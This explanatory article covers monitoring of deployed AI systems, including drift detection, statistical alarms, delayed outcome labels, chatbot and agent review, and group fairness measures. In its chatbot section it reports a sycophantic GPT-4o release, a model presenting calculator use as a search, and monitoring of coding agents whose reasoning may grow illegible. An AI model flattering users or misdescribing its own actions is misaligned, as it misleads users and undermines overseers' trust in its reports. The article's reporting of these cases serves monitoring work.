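# Continuous monitoring of deployed AI systems, and why bias monitoring lags

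## What is continuous monitoring of a deployed AI system?

Continuous monitoring means repeatedly measuring an AI system while people are using it, on a schedule or event by event, with a planned response for when a measurement shows a problem. The systems include credit-scoring models at banks, software that ranks hospital patients by risk, and chatbots. The provider is the organisation that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the one that uses it on real people or tasks, though one company can be both.

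Before release, the provider tests the system under controlled conditions. It runs the system on historical or invented cases, compares the results with known answers, and decides whether the system is good enough to use. Monitoring covers the cases that arrive afterwards, which nobody chose. An audit is an examination at one point in time, often by someone other than the operator. An auditor might reconstruct a thousand of last year's loan decisions, and would probably want the monitoring records to do it.

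Writers do not always distinguish between these terms. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats evaluation before and after release as a continuum, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses "auditing" for continuous checking after release, which is monitoring. The planned response matters more than the label. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failures, points out that detecting a hazard may achieve nothing if nobody has the authority to intervene, and the same applies to detecting a fault in a loan model.

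### A lender as an example

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. A model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, and the lender approves everyone whose estimate is above a cut-off. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic that the law restricts as a basis for treating people differently. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 makes it illegal to refuse credit because of race, sex or religion, among other grounds.

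The outcome label is the later result that shows whether a prediction was right, here whether the borrower repaid. For a one-year loan, the lender learns it about a year after the decision. The lender computes its figures over a window, a batch of recent cases such as one month's applications. A weekly window would show a sudden change sooner but include only about 460 applications from group B.

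Two error rates come up throughout this subject. In this example, an approval is a "positive" decision, and 7,500 of the month's 10,000 applicants would repay a loan and 2,500 would not.

- The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay whom the lender approves. If it approves 6,000 of the 7,500, the rate is 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of people who would not repay whom the lender approves anyway. If it approves 750 of the 2,500, the rate is 30%.

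With these figures, the lender makes 6,750 loans, and 750 of them, or 11%, go bad. In practice, it sees only that 11%. It can't observe whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so it has to estimate both error rates.

### NIST's definition and its six categories

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest official attempt to map the field. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It defines the post-deployment period as beginning once a system is in "at least partial working operation", and monitoring as "any type of measurement, potentially 'continuous'", including tracking, evaluation and data collection. This is broader than the definition given above, since a single field study would qualify and nobody need have planned a response. Rao, Keller and colleagues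 themselves put "continuous" in quotation marks. One participant in their workshops asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", and they list how often to monitor among the open questions, along with how monitoring relates to auditing.

They give three reasons to monitor. An organisation needs to confirm that the system works reliably in real conditions. It needs to catch unforeseen outputs, which can arise because inputs change or because many AI systems respond differently to the same input at different times. It also needs to find the unexpected consequences of using a system in a new setting.

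NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began work on the document with 23 papers and a draft list of categories, which its staff drew up partly by comparing their own scheme with ones that three language models produced from the papers' abstracts. It then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies (33 people), one for outside experts (26) and one for members of the NIST AI Consortium (157). Those figures add up to 216, although the document elsewhere puts the total above 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks into categories, along with excerpts from the collection of papers, which had grown to 87. The resulting scheme is a good guide to what practitioners and researchers talk about, but it doesn't show how often each kind of failure happens.

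| Category | The question NIST attaches to it | What the lender might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The share of approved loans that go bad, month by month |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | How often the scoring service fails to return a score |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | How often loan officers override the score |
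| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Bursts of applications from a single phone |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether each rejected applicant received an explanation |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether credit dries up in some districts as lenders adopt similar models |

Some of these have close counterparts in practice. OpenAI publicly announced on 27 October that it was investigating a possible fault affecting three parts of its programming interface (*6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, 2026), which is operational monitoring in its most familiar form. The phone example comes from Nairobi and appears in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, an ethnography of Kenyan credit scoring by Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026). An interviewee at Moonshot, a supplier of credit-scoring technology, told them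 that 20 applications from one device in ten days, under four phone numbers, would look "weird". Rao and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, and none of them has fairness or bias in its name.

### Why a test before release goes out of date

A test before release measures how a particular version of a system performs on a particular collection of cases. Drift is change over time in the inputs, in the outcomes, or in the relation between them, and any of these can make the test result a poor guide. Write $X$ for what the model knows about an applicant and $Y$ for whether the applicant repays. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

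$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, uses this identity to define three kinds of drift based on which factor changes.

**Input drift**, or covariate shift, is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. For example, the lender runs an advertising campaign that attracts younger applicants with short credit histories. Applicants with the same characteristics repay as often as before, but the model now scores many more applicants of a kind that was rare in its training data. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* explains that a revised screening procedure in a hospital can have the same effect, by making the laboratory values that a model relies on less common.

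**Outcome drift**, or label shift, is a change in $P(Y)$ while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. Suppose a recession cuts the number of the lender's 10,000 applicants who would repay from 7,500 to 6,000, and the model still approves 80% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not. The lender now approves 4,800 people who will repay and 1,200 who will not, so bad loans rise from 11% to 20% of the total, even though the model separates good risks from bad as well as before. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy and several other common measures depend on how frequent the outcome is, so an alarm based on them can go off when the classifier has not changed.

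Something similar happened at the US Veterans Health Administration, which scores more than five million patients on their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recomputed the scores for 2016 to 2020 and compared them with the patients' outcomes. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who were later hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate rose only from 8.5% to 8.8%, but across so many patients, that increase meant about 18,288 more false alarms.

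Most of this seems to be outcome drift. The outcome became rarer, falling from 3.76% of patients to 2.97%, while the cut-off still flagged a tenth of patients. Even if the score had caught the same proportion of true cases in both years, the 18.3% would have dropped to about 14.4%. Kolla and colleagues also found that many inputs had shifted, but retraining the model without the suspect variables did not reduce the drift.

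**Concept drift** is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the relation the model is trained to learn. It occurs when people with the same recorded characteristics start to behave differently. Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, trained a model on American mortgages from 2006 and applied it to mortgages from 2010, after the financial crisis. The overall default rate had fallen from 2.88% to 0.58%, mainly because banks had stopped lending to risky applicants. Yet for borrowers with credit scores below 706, the old model predicted that 2.4% would default, and 2.77% did. Anyone watching only the overall default rate would have concluded that things were going well. The error is modest, and both researchers are affiliated with Stratyfy, a vendor of credit models, but the example shows how one kind of drift can hide another when, as usually happens, real events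 change several factors at once.

Sometimes the system itself changes. In April 2026 Anthropic traced a month of complaints about its coding assistant to three product changes: a new default for how much the model reasons, a fault that discarded its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be less wordy. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), customers who used the model directly through the programming interface were unaffected, so a test of the model alone would probably have missed the problem. Testing each update before release can catch only the faults that the tests cover. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that proved sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* reports that the evaluations had "generally looked good" and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to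 like it.

People also adapt to a system once it affects them. This is a case of performative prediction, in which the distribution of cases depends on the model in use (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured the effect in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a phone app that predicted users' characteristics, such as income, from how they called and texted, and offered money to participants whom the app classified in a particular way. When participants learned how the rule worked, the performance of standard models fell by 23% on average. A method that accounted in advance for how hard each behaviour was to fake reduced the loss to about 8%.

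A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that customers had worked out that busy accounts earned higher credit limits, so the bank capped how much account activity could raise a limit. Another participant from a large bank said that it updated its models of existing customers every month.

In the Kenyan interviews, a product manager recalled scorecards with a Gini coefficient of 0.80 to 0.85, followed by defaults of 15% to 30%. The Gini coefficient runs from 0 for random ordering to 1 for perfect separation of those who repay from those who default. Mwesigwa and colleagues read the mismatch as a sign that the true Gini was far lower. But the reported Gini could have been accurate, because it measures only the order in which a model ranks people, and that order can be right even when far more people default than the lender expected. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol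 for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) identifies this as the danger in relying on a stable ranking measure, since lenders use the predicted probabilities of default to set prices and cut-offs.

Not every system decays. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in the veterans' score between 2016 and 2018, and problems began with the pandemic. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) describes a credit model whose advantage over its predecessor held steady through six months of later data. Its operator still continuously compares recent data with data from the training period, which is sensible because a test before release cannot show whether or when a new system will decay.

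### Who can monitor, and what each can see

Suppose the lender bought its model from a software company, the provider. The provider has the training data and the model's internal workings, but sees the lender's decisions and the repayments only if the lender shares them. The lender, as deployer, has every application, decision and repayment, but may not know how the model arrives at a score. Rao and colleagues found the same split with large general-purpose models, whose developers often do not know what customers use them for. In medicine, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift and stability while the organisations that adopt a product monitor how safely it fits into clinical work. It adds that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations.

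A regulator usually has an intermediate level of access. Vadlamani and colleagues describe this access as "grey-box" (partial) or "white-box" (full). The regulator may review documentation and logs, and in some cases the system itself. Outside researchers generally have "black-box" access, which lets them submit inputs and observe outputs. They could send the lender's model pairs of invented applications that differ in one detail, if the lender allowed it, but they could not learn who repaid.

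The people affected by a system have information that none of the others hold. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a standing channel through which anyone who deals with a system can report a suspected problem, with the reports pooled over time to reveal patterns. A rejected applicant cannot tell from one letter whether the model is at fault, but several hundred similar reports might show it. However, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people will stay silent if reporting is a burden or if they do not know that they can report. An applicant may not even know that a model made the decision.

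## How does monitoring work, from log to response?

Monitoring turns a record of individual cases into a decision about whether to change something. The lender in the example would log every application, compare recent figures with a baseline, raise an alert when the difference passed a limit, and have someone find out why. The comparison and the alert are the hard part, because the most useful figures depend on outcomes the lender doesn't have yet.

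### The log, the baseline and the limits

For each application, the log should hold the model's inputs, its version, the score, the cut-off in force, the decision, and any change a loan officer made. The lender adds the repayment record when it arrives. The version number is easy to leave out, but without it nobody can tell whether the applicants changed or the software did. Gaps in the log are hard to fill later. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that disabled logging along with the filters, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer.

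Logs also contain private information. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how to review logs without exposing that information, and Rao and colleagues note that a company may need consent before it can legally share them. When a system runs across many servers, assembling the full record of one case can be difficult.

The baseline usually comes from pre-release testing or from an early period when the system seemed to work. The test cases may differ from live cases, and the early period may already include a fault. Some operators have no baseline, and one of NIST's participants asked, "Were performance baselines established?"

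The operator then has to decide how much deterioration it will accept. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, write this as a choice between two hypotheses:

$$H_0: M_{t_0} - M_{t_1} \le \tau \qquad\qquad H_1: M_{t_0} - M_{t_1} > \tau$$

Here $M$ is a measure of performance such as accuracy, $t_0$ is a time before release and $t_1$ is a time after it. The threshold $\tau$ is the largest drop the operator will tolerate, and choosing it takes medical or commercial judgement. The operator separately chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate. A hospital that set $\tau$ at two percentage points and the false-alarm rate at 5% would raise an alarm only when the data showed, at that level of confidence, that accuracy had fallen by more than two points.

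### Testing for input drift

Inputs are available as soon as a case arrives, so many monitors start with them. A two-sample test compares a batch of recent cases with a batch from the baseline period and measures whether they differ by more than chance would explain. For a single numerical input, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_1(x) - F_0(x) \right|$$

$F_0(x)$ is the share of baseline applicants whose value is $x$ or less, and $F_1(x)$ is the same share in the current window. The test statistic $D$ is the largest gap between the two shares at any value of $x$. With $n_0$ and $n_1$ cases in the two batches, the difference is significant at the 5% level when $D$ exceeds roughly $1.36\sqrt{(n_0+n_1)/(n_0 n_1)}$. For two months of 10,000 applications each, the threshold is about 0.019. If 30% of applicants in the baseline month had credit histories shorter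 than three years and 33% do now, $D$ is at least 0.03 and the test raises an alarm.

With large batches, the test also detects shifts too small to matter. The lender would have to run it separately on every input, and with 40 inputs at the 5% level, it should expect about two false alarms a month even if nothing has changed. Dolin and colleagues recommend procedures that limit the expected share of alarms that are false.

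To compare many inputs together, an operator can use a distance measure called maximum mean discrepancy, which relies on a function $k$ that scores how similar two cases are:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The first term is the average similarity between pairs of baseline cases, the second is the same for pairs of recent cases, and the third compares baseline cases with recent ones. If both batches come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the distance is zero. If they are 0.60, 0.64 and 0.55, the squared distance is 0.60 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.14. To judge whether 0.14 is large, the analyst pools the two batches, splits them at random many times, and counts how often the squared distance is at least that large.

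Input drift does not always harm performance. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital starts to admit more young adults, the inputs shift, but the model may well do better than before because its training data included plenty of young adults and their risk is lower and easier to predict. In the lender's case, the extra applicants with short histories reduce performance only if the model is worse at scoring them.

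The opposite case, where outcomes change but inputs don't, is more dangerous. In a recession, people with the same application forms as last year may default more often, and a test on inputs cannot detect this. Dolin and colleagues propose testing first for a shift in the data, then for a loss of performance if a shift appears. They include a test for concept drift, but it compares inputs and outcomes jointly, so it needs outcome labels. An operator who ran only the input tests, and checked performance only when one of them found a shift, would miss the rise in defaults.

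Some input shifts also go undetected because nobody records the characteristic that changed. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes a screening tool for diabetic eye disease that passes validation on a mix of sites and cameras but is then used mainly in hospitals with poorer imaging. Counting patients by camera type would reveal the change, but only if the hospitals log the camera type.

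### A label-free monitor in seven hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients to test a monitor that needs no outcome labels. The patients had stayed on general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Every 24 hours, the monitored model used 91 inputs, such as laboratory results, to estimate each patient's chance of dying in hospital within the next two weeks. The monitor reduced each patient's inputs to a classifier's output scores, then used maximum mean discrepancy to compare recent scores with those from a reference set. The window of recent scores covered 14 days, because the average stay was just under two weeks, and moved forward one day at a time.

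The monitor detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two kinds of blood test. With this shift, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. That is a large loss, because AUROC is a ranking measure that runs from 0.5 for random ordering to 1 for perfect ordering. The monitor found no shift when two other hospitals upgraded their troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. Detection also depended on window length. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they treated the pandemic months as one batch, but 14-day windows revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

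Subasri and colleagues then retrained the model whenever the monitor detected a shift, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best version trained on the previous 60 days of patients. The monitor could detect a shift without outcome labels, but retraining required them, and the researchers chose the 60-day period partly to allow for labels that arrived late. They tested the system on old records, so no doctor acted on an alert. They also seem to have tuned the retraining on the same 18 months of data that they used to measure its benefit, so the gain would probably be smaller on new data.

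### Tracking performance when outcomes are late or missing

A monitor that tracks only scores cannot show whether the predictions are still accurate. The lender needs repayment records to check that, so for one-year loans, the accuracy it measures today is that of decisions it made a year ago.

The lender can use an earlier signal as a substitute, such as a missed payment in the first three months. This gives a warning nine months sooner, provided that early missed payments still predict default as well as they used to. A hospital can ask specialists to label a small number of cases, chosen because the model is least certain about them. Dolin and colleagues list both approaches among the open research problems, along with methods that estimate performance from the model's own uncertainty. For example, if the model gives 6,750 approved borrowers an average default risk of 11%, the lender can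 expect about 740 defaults without waiting for any of them. But this estimate holds only while the predicted probabilities are accurate, and concept drift makes them inaccurate.

The lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. This is the problem of selective labels. The lender could approve a few of these applicants at random and see whether they repay. In the example, it rejects 3,250 people a month, of whom 1,750 would not repay. Approving 1% of all rejected applicants would mean about 33 extra loans a month, of which about 18 would default. The lender would bear those losses to check whether its cut-off was still in the right place, and after a year it would have only about 390 cases to judge by.

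### The cumulative-sum chart

Where labels do arrive quickly, a simple chart can detect a slow decline. Suppose the lender also uses software to read incomes from payslips, and clerks check 1,000 readings a week. The software normally gets 5% wrong. A fixed limit of, say, 7% would catch a sudden failure but might never catch a gradual one. The cumulative-sum chart adds up small excesses from week to week:

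$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \text{baseline} - \text{slack})$$

Here $x_t$ is this week's error rate, and the slack allows for ordinary variation. With a baseline of 5%, a slack of 0.5 points and an alarm limit of 2 points, an error rate adds to the total only if it exceeds 5.5%.

| Week | Error rate | Excess over 5.5% | Running total $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.8% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
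| 3 | 6.1% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The total passes 2 in week five and triggers the alarm, even though the error rate fell slightly that week and never came near 7%. The zero in the formula keeps the total from going negative during a long good period, which would hide a later decline in performance.

Whether these settings are sensible depends on how many cases the clerks check. If they check 1,000 a week and the true error rate stays at 5%, the chart would give a false alarm about once every six years, by a standard approximation. If they check 200 a week, the weekly figure varies much more by chance, so the same chart would give a false alarm about every eleven weeks, and staff would probably start to ignore it.

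### A sequential method

Repeated checking also raises the risk of false alarms. An operator who runs a test at the 5% level every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks are independent. Sequential methods control the overall risk no matter how often the operator checks. WATCH, a method from Prinster and colleagues, does this using an imaginary gambler.

Each time an outcome arrives, the method measures the prediction's error and ranks it among the errors on reference cases. It converts the rank to a number $p$ between 0 and 1, which is small when the error is unusually large. If nothing has changed, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that some values of $p$ are more likely than others. A bet on small values multiplies the gambler's money by $1 - (p - 0.5)$, so an error with $p = 0.1$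 multiplies it by 1.4, and 14 such errors in a row would take it past 100 units.

As long as nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's wealth will *ever* reach $c$ times its starting value is at most $1/c$. An operator that raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 100 times its starting value therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Prinster and colleagues add a way to tolerate harmless input drift. A second betting test checks only whether the inputs have changed. When it detects a change, the method gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new arrivals, so that it compares young patients mainly with other young patients. If the main alarm still goes off, the inputs have changed too much for the adjustment to work. If it goes off while the inputs look stable, the likely cause is concept drift.

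Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on benchmark data with artificial shifts, 200 times per dataset. On medical-expenditure data, it detected a harmful change after 116 cases on average, against 537 for an earlier method that tracked errors directly, with both limited to a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm. On two other datasets, the averages were 190 against 603 and 173 against 803. Most of this speed comes from the betting, since the ordinary version without the new weights needed only 115 cases on the medical data. The weights reduce unnecessary alarms. When the researchers introduced a harmless shift, only the ordinary version raised an alarm.

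The guarantee requires that new cases do not depend on the order of earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues added this condition to their central theorem after finding a counterexample, and they report that the correction does not affect their experiments. The method also needs an outcome label for every case it uses, so for one-year loans, the delay of 116 cases begins only when the first repayments are due.

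### From alert to response

An alert means that a figure has passed a limit, and the cause may be trivial. The examiner, usually an analyst, should first check whether a data feed has failed or someone has changed the units of a field, and then whether the date matches a new model version. The examiner should consider whether the applicants or the economy have changed only after these checks. What happens next is often unsettled. NIST's participants asked who could act on a finding, and one said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

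If an update caused the problem, the operator can roll it back. Anthropic did this with two of the three changes that degraded its coding assistant in spring 2026. It lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and restored it on 7 April, after users complained. It added the instruction to be less wordy on 16 April and removed it on 20 April, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop. The third change contained a bug, which Anthropic took over a week to trace and fixed on 10 April. Rollback is quick once the operator knows which change to reverse, but Anthropic spent much of that time identifying the changes responsible.

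Rollback doesn't help when the problem comes from a change in the world rather than in the software. The operator can then retrain the model on recent cases, although Subasri and colleagues warn that this can make a model lose what it learned from older data or fit the latest batch too closely. While it gathers enough labels to retrain, the lender might send applicants near the cut-off to loan officers or stop using the model. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* notes that a widely used sepsis alert had to be switched off during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not handle the change in patients. Suspending a system is safe only if staff can still do the work without it.

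### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so without extra care. The nurses respond, and their care prevents deterioration in 15 of the 40. The log now shows 25 correct warnings out of 100, so the model's measured precision is 25%, although it would have been 40% without the extra care. Measured precision falls further as staff prevent more cases. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model will learn to rate such patients as fairly safe and may stop flagging them, so the nurses would no longer step in.

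A prediction can also appear right because of how the lender acted on it. If the lender charges riskier applicants more interest, the higher payments may push some of them into default. In both cases, the monitor compares a prediction with an outcome that the prediction helped to produce.

An operator can reduce the problem by recording what staff did after each prediction and comparing similar patients who did and didn't receive extra care. The comparison is imperfect because nurses choose whom to treat for reasons the record may not contain. Withholding the alert for a random few would give a cleaner comparison, but few hospitals would accept that for a dangerous condition. A better compromise might be to compare patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. Rao and colleagues report that a participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects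 drift monitoring, but they don't answer the question.

### Chatbots and agents

A lender can check a model's predictions against whether borrowers repay, but a chatbot's advice on how to write a difficult letter has no single right answer to compare it with. The chatbot's operator therefore has to define particular faults and have a person or another model look for them in a sample of conversations.

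OpenAI's procedure is the best documented. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to grade conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tools. Each grader follows fixed instructions and labels only the chatbot's last reply. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

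OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) replays old conversations with a new model, mainly to forecast its behaviour before release. The forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, which is good for rare events, but one failed badly. "Calculator hacking" is OpenAI's name for a model's habit of using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, then measured 35.2 in real use. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. This is a strong argument for monitoring, because even a test built from real conversations was wrong by a factor of 21, and only measurement after release revealed the error.

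Finding rare faults requires very large samples. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that 100,000 conversations give a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a fault that occurs in 0.003% of them. In general, a 95% chance requires a sample about three times the inverse of the fault's rate. A fault that occurs once in 200,000 messages, which OpenAI gives as the lower limit of its approach, therefore requires a sample of about 600,000 messages.

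The grader's mistakes also matter more when faults are rare. Suppose 35 replies in 100,000 are faulty and the grader catches all of them, but also wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000. It will flag about 100 good replies along with the 35 bad ones, so people need to check a sample of the flagged replies. An operator that keeps the same grader can still follow the trend reasonably well, but results from before and after a change of grader aren't comparable.

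The wording of the question can also distort the result. Anthropic has a system in which its model Claude reads sampled conversations and answers fixed questions about each one. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran the system for three outside research groups, on about 250,000 conversations per group. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small, and the results will overstate how often things go wrong. The appendix recommends offering an explicit "nothing notable" option.

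Privacy limits what these samples cover. Williams and colleagues left out users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve models, along with temporary chats, business customers and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. The rates may be quite different in those conversations. In Anthropic's pilot, the researchers received only summaries of groups of conversations, and the system dropped any group with too few users. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the summaries and failed. But dropping small groups could also hide a serious fault that affects only a handful of users.

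Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, leave a longer record to examine than models that only reply. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI has a model review its internal coding agents' tool use and written reasoning after each session, and passes suspicious cases to people. Because the review happens afterward, it can improve the next session but cannot stop a harmful action in time. It also depends on the reasoning being readable and honest, and OpenAI acknowledges that some faults may become undetectable if future models reason less legibly.

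Users notice things that graders miss. Their reports led Anthropic to three coding assistant faults, which internal tests had not reproduced at first. But the company found the early complaints hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. Rao and colleagues quote a participant who expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, so the number of complaints is a poor estimate of how common a fault is. Incident reports, which describe particular harms or near misses, are more detailed but even less representative. Participants thought incident databases depended heavily on news coverage, and each database has its own criteria for what to include.

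### Cost and timing

NIST's participants described many ordinary obstacles. Monitoring takes computing power and staff, qualified people are hard to hire, and human review is especially expensive. One participant complained that an organisation could take months to approve a field study. Some operators avoid the cost by not monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found post-release surveillance plans for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

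A tight budget also affects what people measure. Participants mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to get. For the lender, this would mean having many input-drift charts but nobody assigned to follow up on last year's loans.

How often to measure remains unsettled. NIST's participants asked whether checks should follow a schedule or be triggered by particular events, and the question of when to stop re-evaluating a model also comes up in the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed. The answer surely depends on what is being measured. Checking every hour whether the scoring service responds takes very little computing and could catch a failure the same morning. Computing the default rate every hour would be pointless, because the outcomes take a year to arrive and a few hours' loans are too few to show anything. A new model version is a good reason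 to check everything again, whatever the date.

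## How is bias between groups measured in a running system?

The measurements described so far cover everyone a system deals with, so they can hold steady while one group's results get worse. Suppose a hospital model is wrong about 5% of patients in each of two groups, and the larger group makes up 80% of all patients. After an update, the error rate falls to 4% in the larger group and rises to 9% in the smaller one. The overall rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 9%, which is still 5%. The hospital would notice the change only if it computed the rate for each group separately.

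Bias here means a systematic difference between demographic groups in a system's decisions or errors. Monitoring it means measuring these differences repeatedly while the system is in use. The operator has to know which group each person belongs to, and many operators don't record this. The operator also has to choose what to compare, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same month of loan decisions was biased.

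### The main measures

In the table, $\hat Y = 1$ means the lender approves an applicant, $Y = 1$ means the applicant would repay, and $S$ is the model's score. $P_A$ and $P_B$ are probabilities within groups A and B.

| Measure | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P_A(\hat Y=1) = P_B(\hat Y=1)$ | Both groups have the same approval rate |
| Four-fifths ratio | $P_B(\hat Y=1) \,/\, P_A(\hat Y=1) \ge 0.8$ | The lower approval rate is at least 80% of the higher one |
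| Equal opportunity | $P_A(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1) = P_B(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1)$ | Both groups have the same true positive rate |
| Equalised odds | Equal opportunity, and $P_A(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=0) = P_B(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=0)$ | Both groups have the same true and false positive rates |
| Calibration within groups | $P_A(Y=1 \mid S=s) = P_B(Y=1 \mid S=s)$ for every $s$ | A given score means the same chance of repaying in both groups |

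The lender has raised its cut-off since the month described earlier, so it now approves 6,060 of its 10,000 applicants instead of 6,750. It approves 4,960 of the 8,000 applicants from group A (62%) and 1,100 of the 2,000 from group B (55%). The gap in approval rates is 7 percentage points, and the ratio is 0.55 / 0.62 = 0.89. The ratio is above the four-fifths threshold, which comes from US guidance on hiring and is only a rule of thumb for a lender. Neither figure rules out chance as an explanation for the gap.

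The ratio also depends on whether the lender counts approvals or refusals. If it approved 95% of group A and 90% of group B, the ratio of approval rates would be about 0.95, which is close to equal, even though the lender was refusing group B twice as often.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing applicants carefully in group A and almost at random in group B, as long as the approval rates matched. If the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity also rules out a model that predicts every outcome correctly. These are good objections to using demographic parity as a target, but it has a practical advantage for monitoring because the lender can compute it on the day of the decision,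 without outcome labels.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that two situations with quite different causes, and different intuitive answers about what is fair, can produce identical figures on every measure that uses only the decision or score, the group and the outcome. The lender therefore needs other evidence to explain any gap it finds.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose for a moment that the lender could see how every applicant would behave, including those it rejects.

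| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Would repay | 6,200 (77.5%) | 1,300 (65%) |
| Approved | 4,960 (62%) | 1,100 (55%) |
| Approved and would repay | 4,464 | 990 |
| Share of approved who would repay | 90% | 90% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 76.2% |
| False positive rate | 27.6% | 15.7% |

Group B has a lower approval rate than group A. But among applicants who would repay, those in group B are more likely to be approved, so group A is worse off by the equal opportunity measure. The share of approved borrowers who repay is the same in both groups, which is called predictive parity.

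Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that conflicts like this are usually unavoidable. Her result rests on an equation that holds within any group:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, the share of the group who would repay. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of approved applicants who would repay, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The equation follows from counting approvals. Among $N$ applicants, the lender correctly approves $p \cdot \text{TPR} \cdot N$ and wrongly approves $(1-p) \cdot \text{FPR} \cdot N$. The ratio of wrong to correct approvals is $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$.

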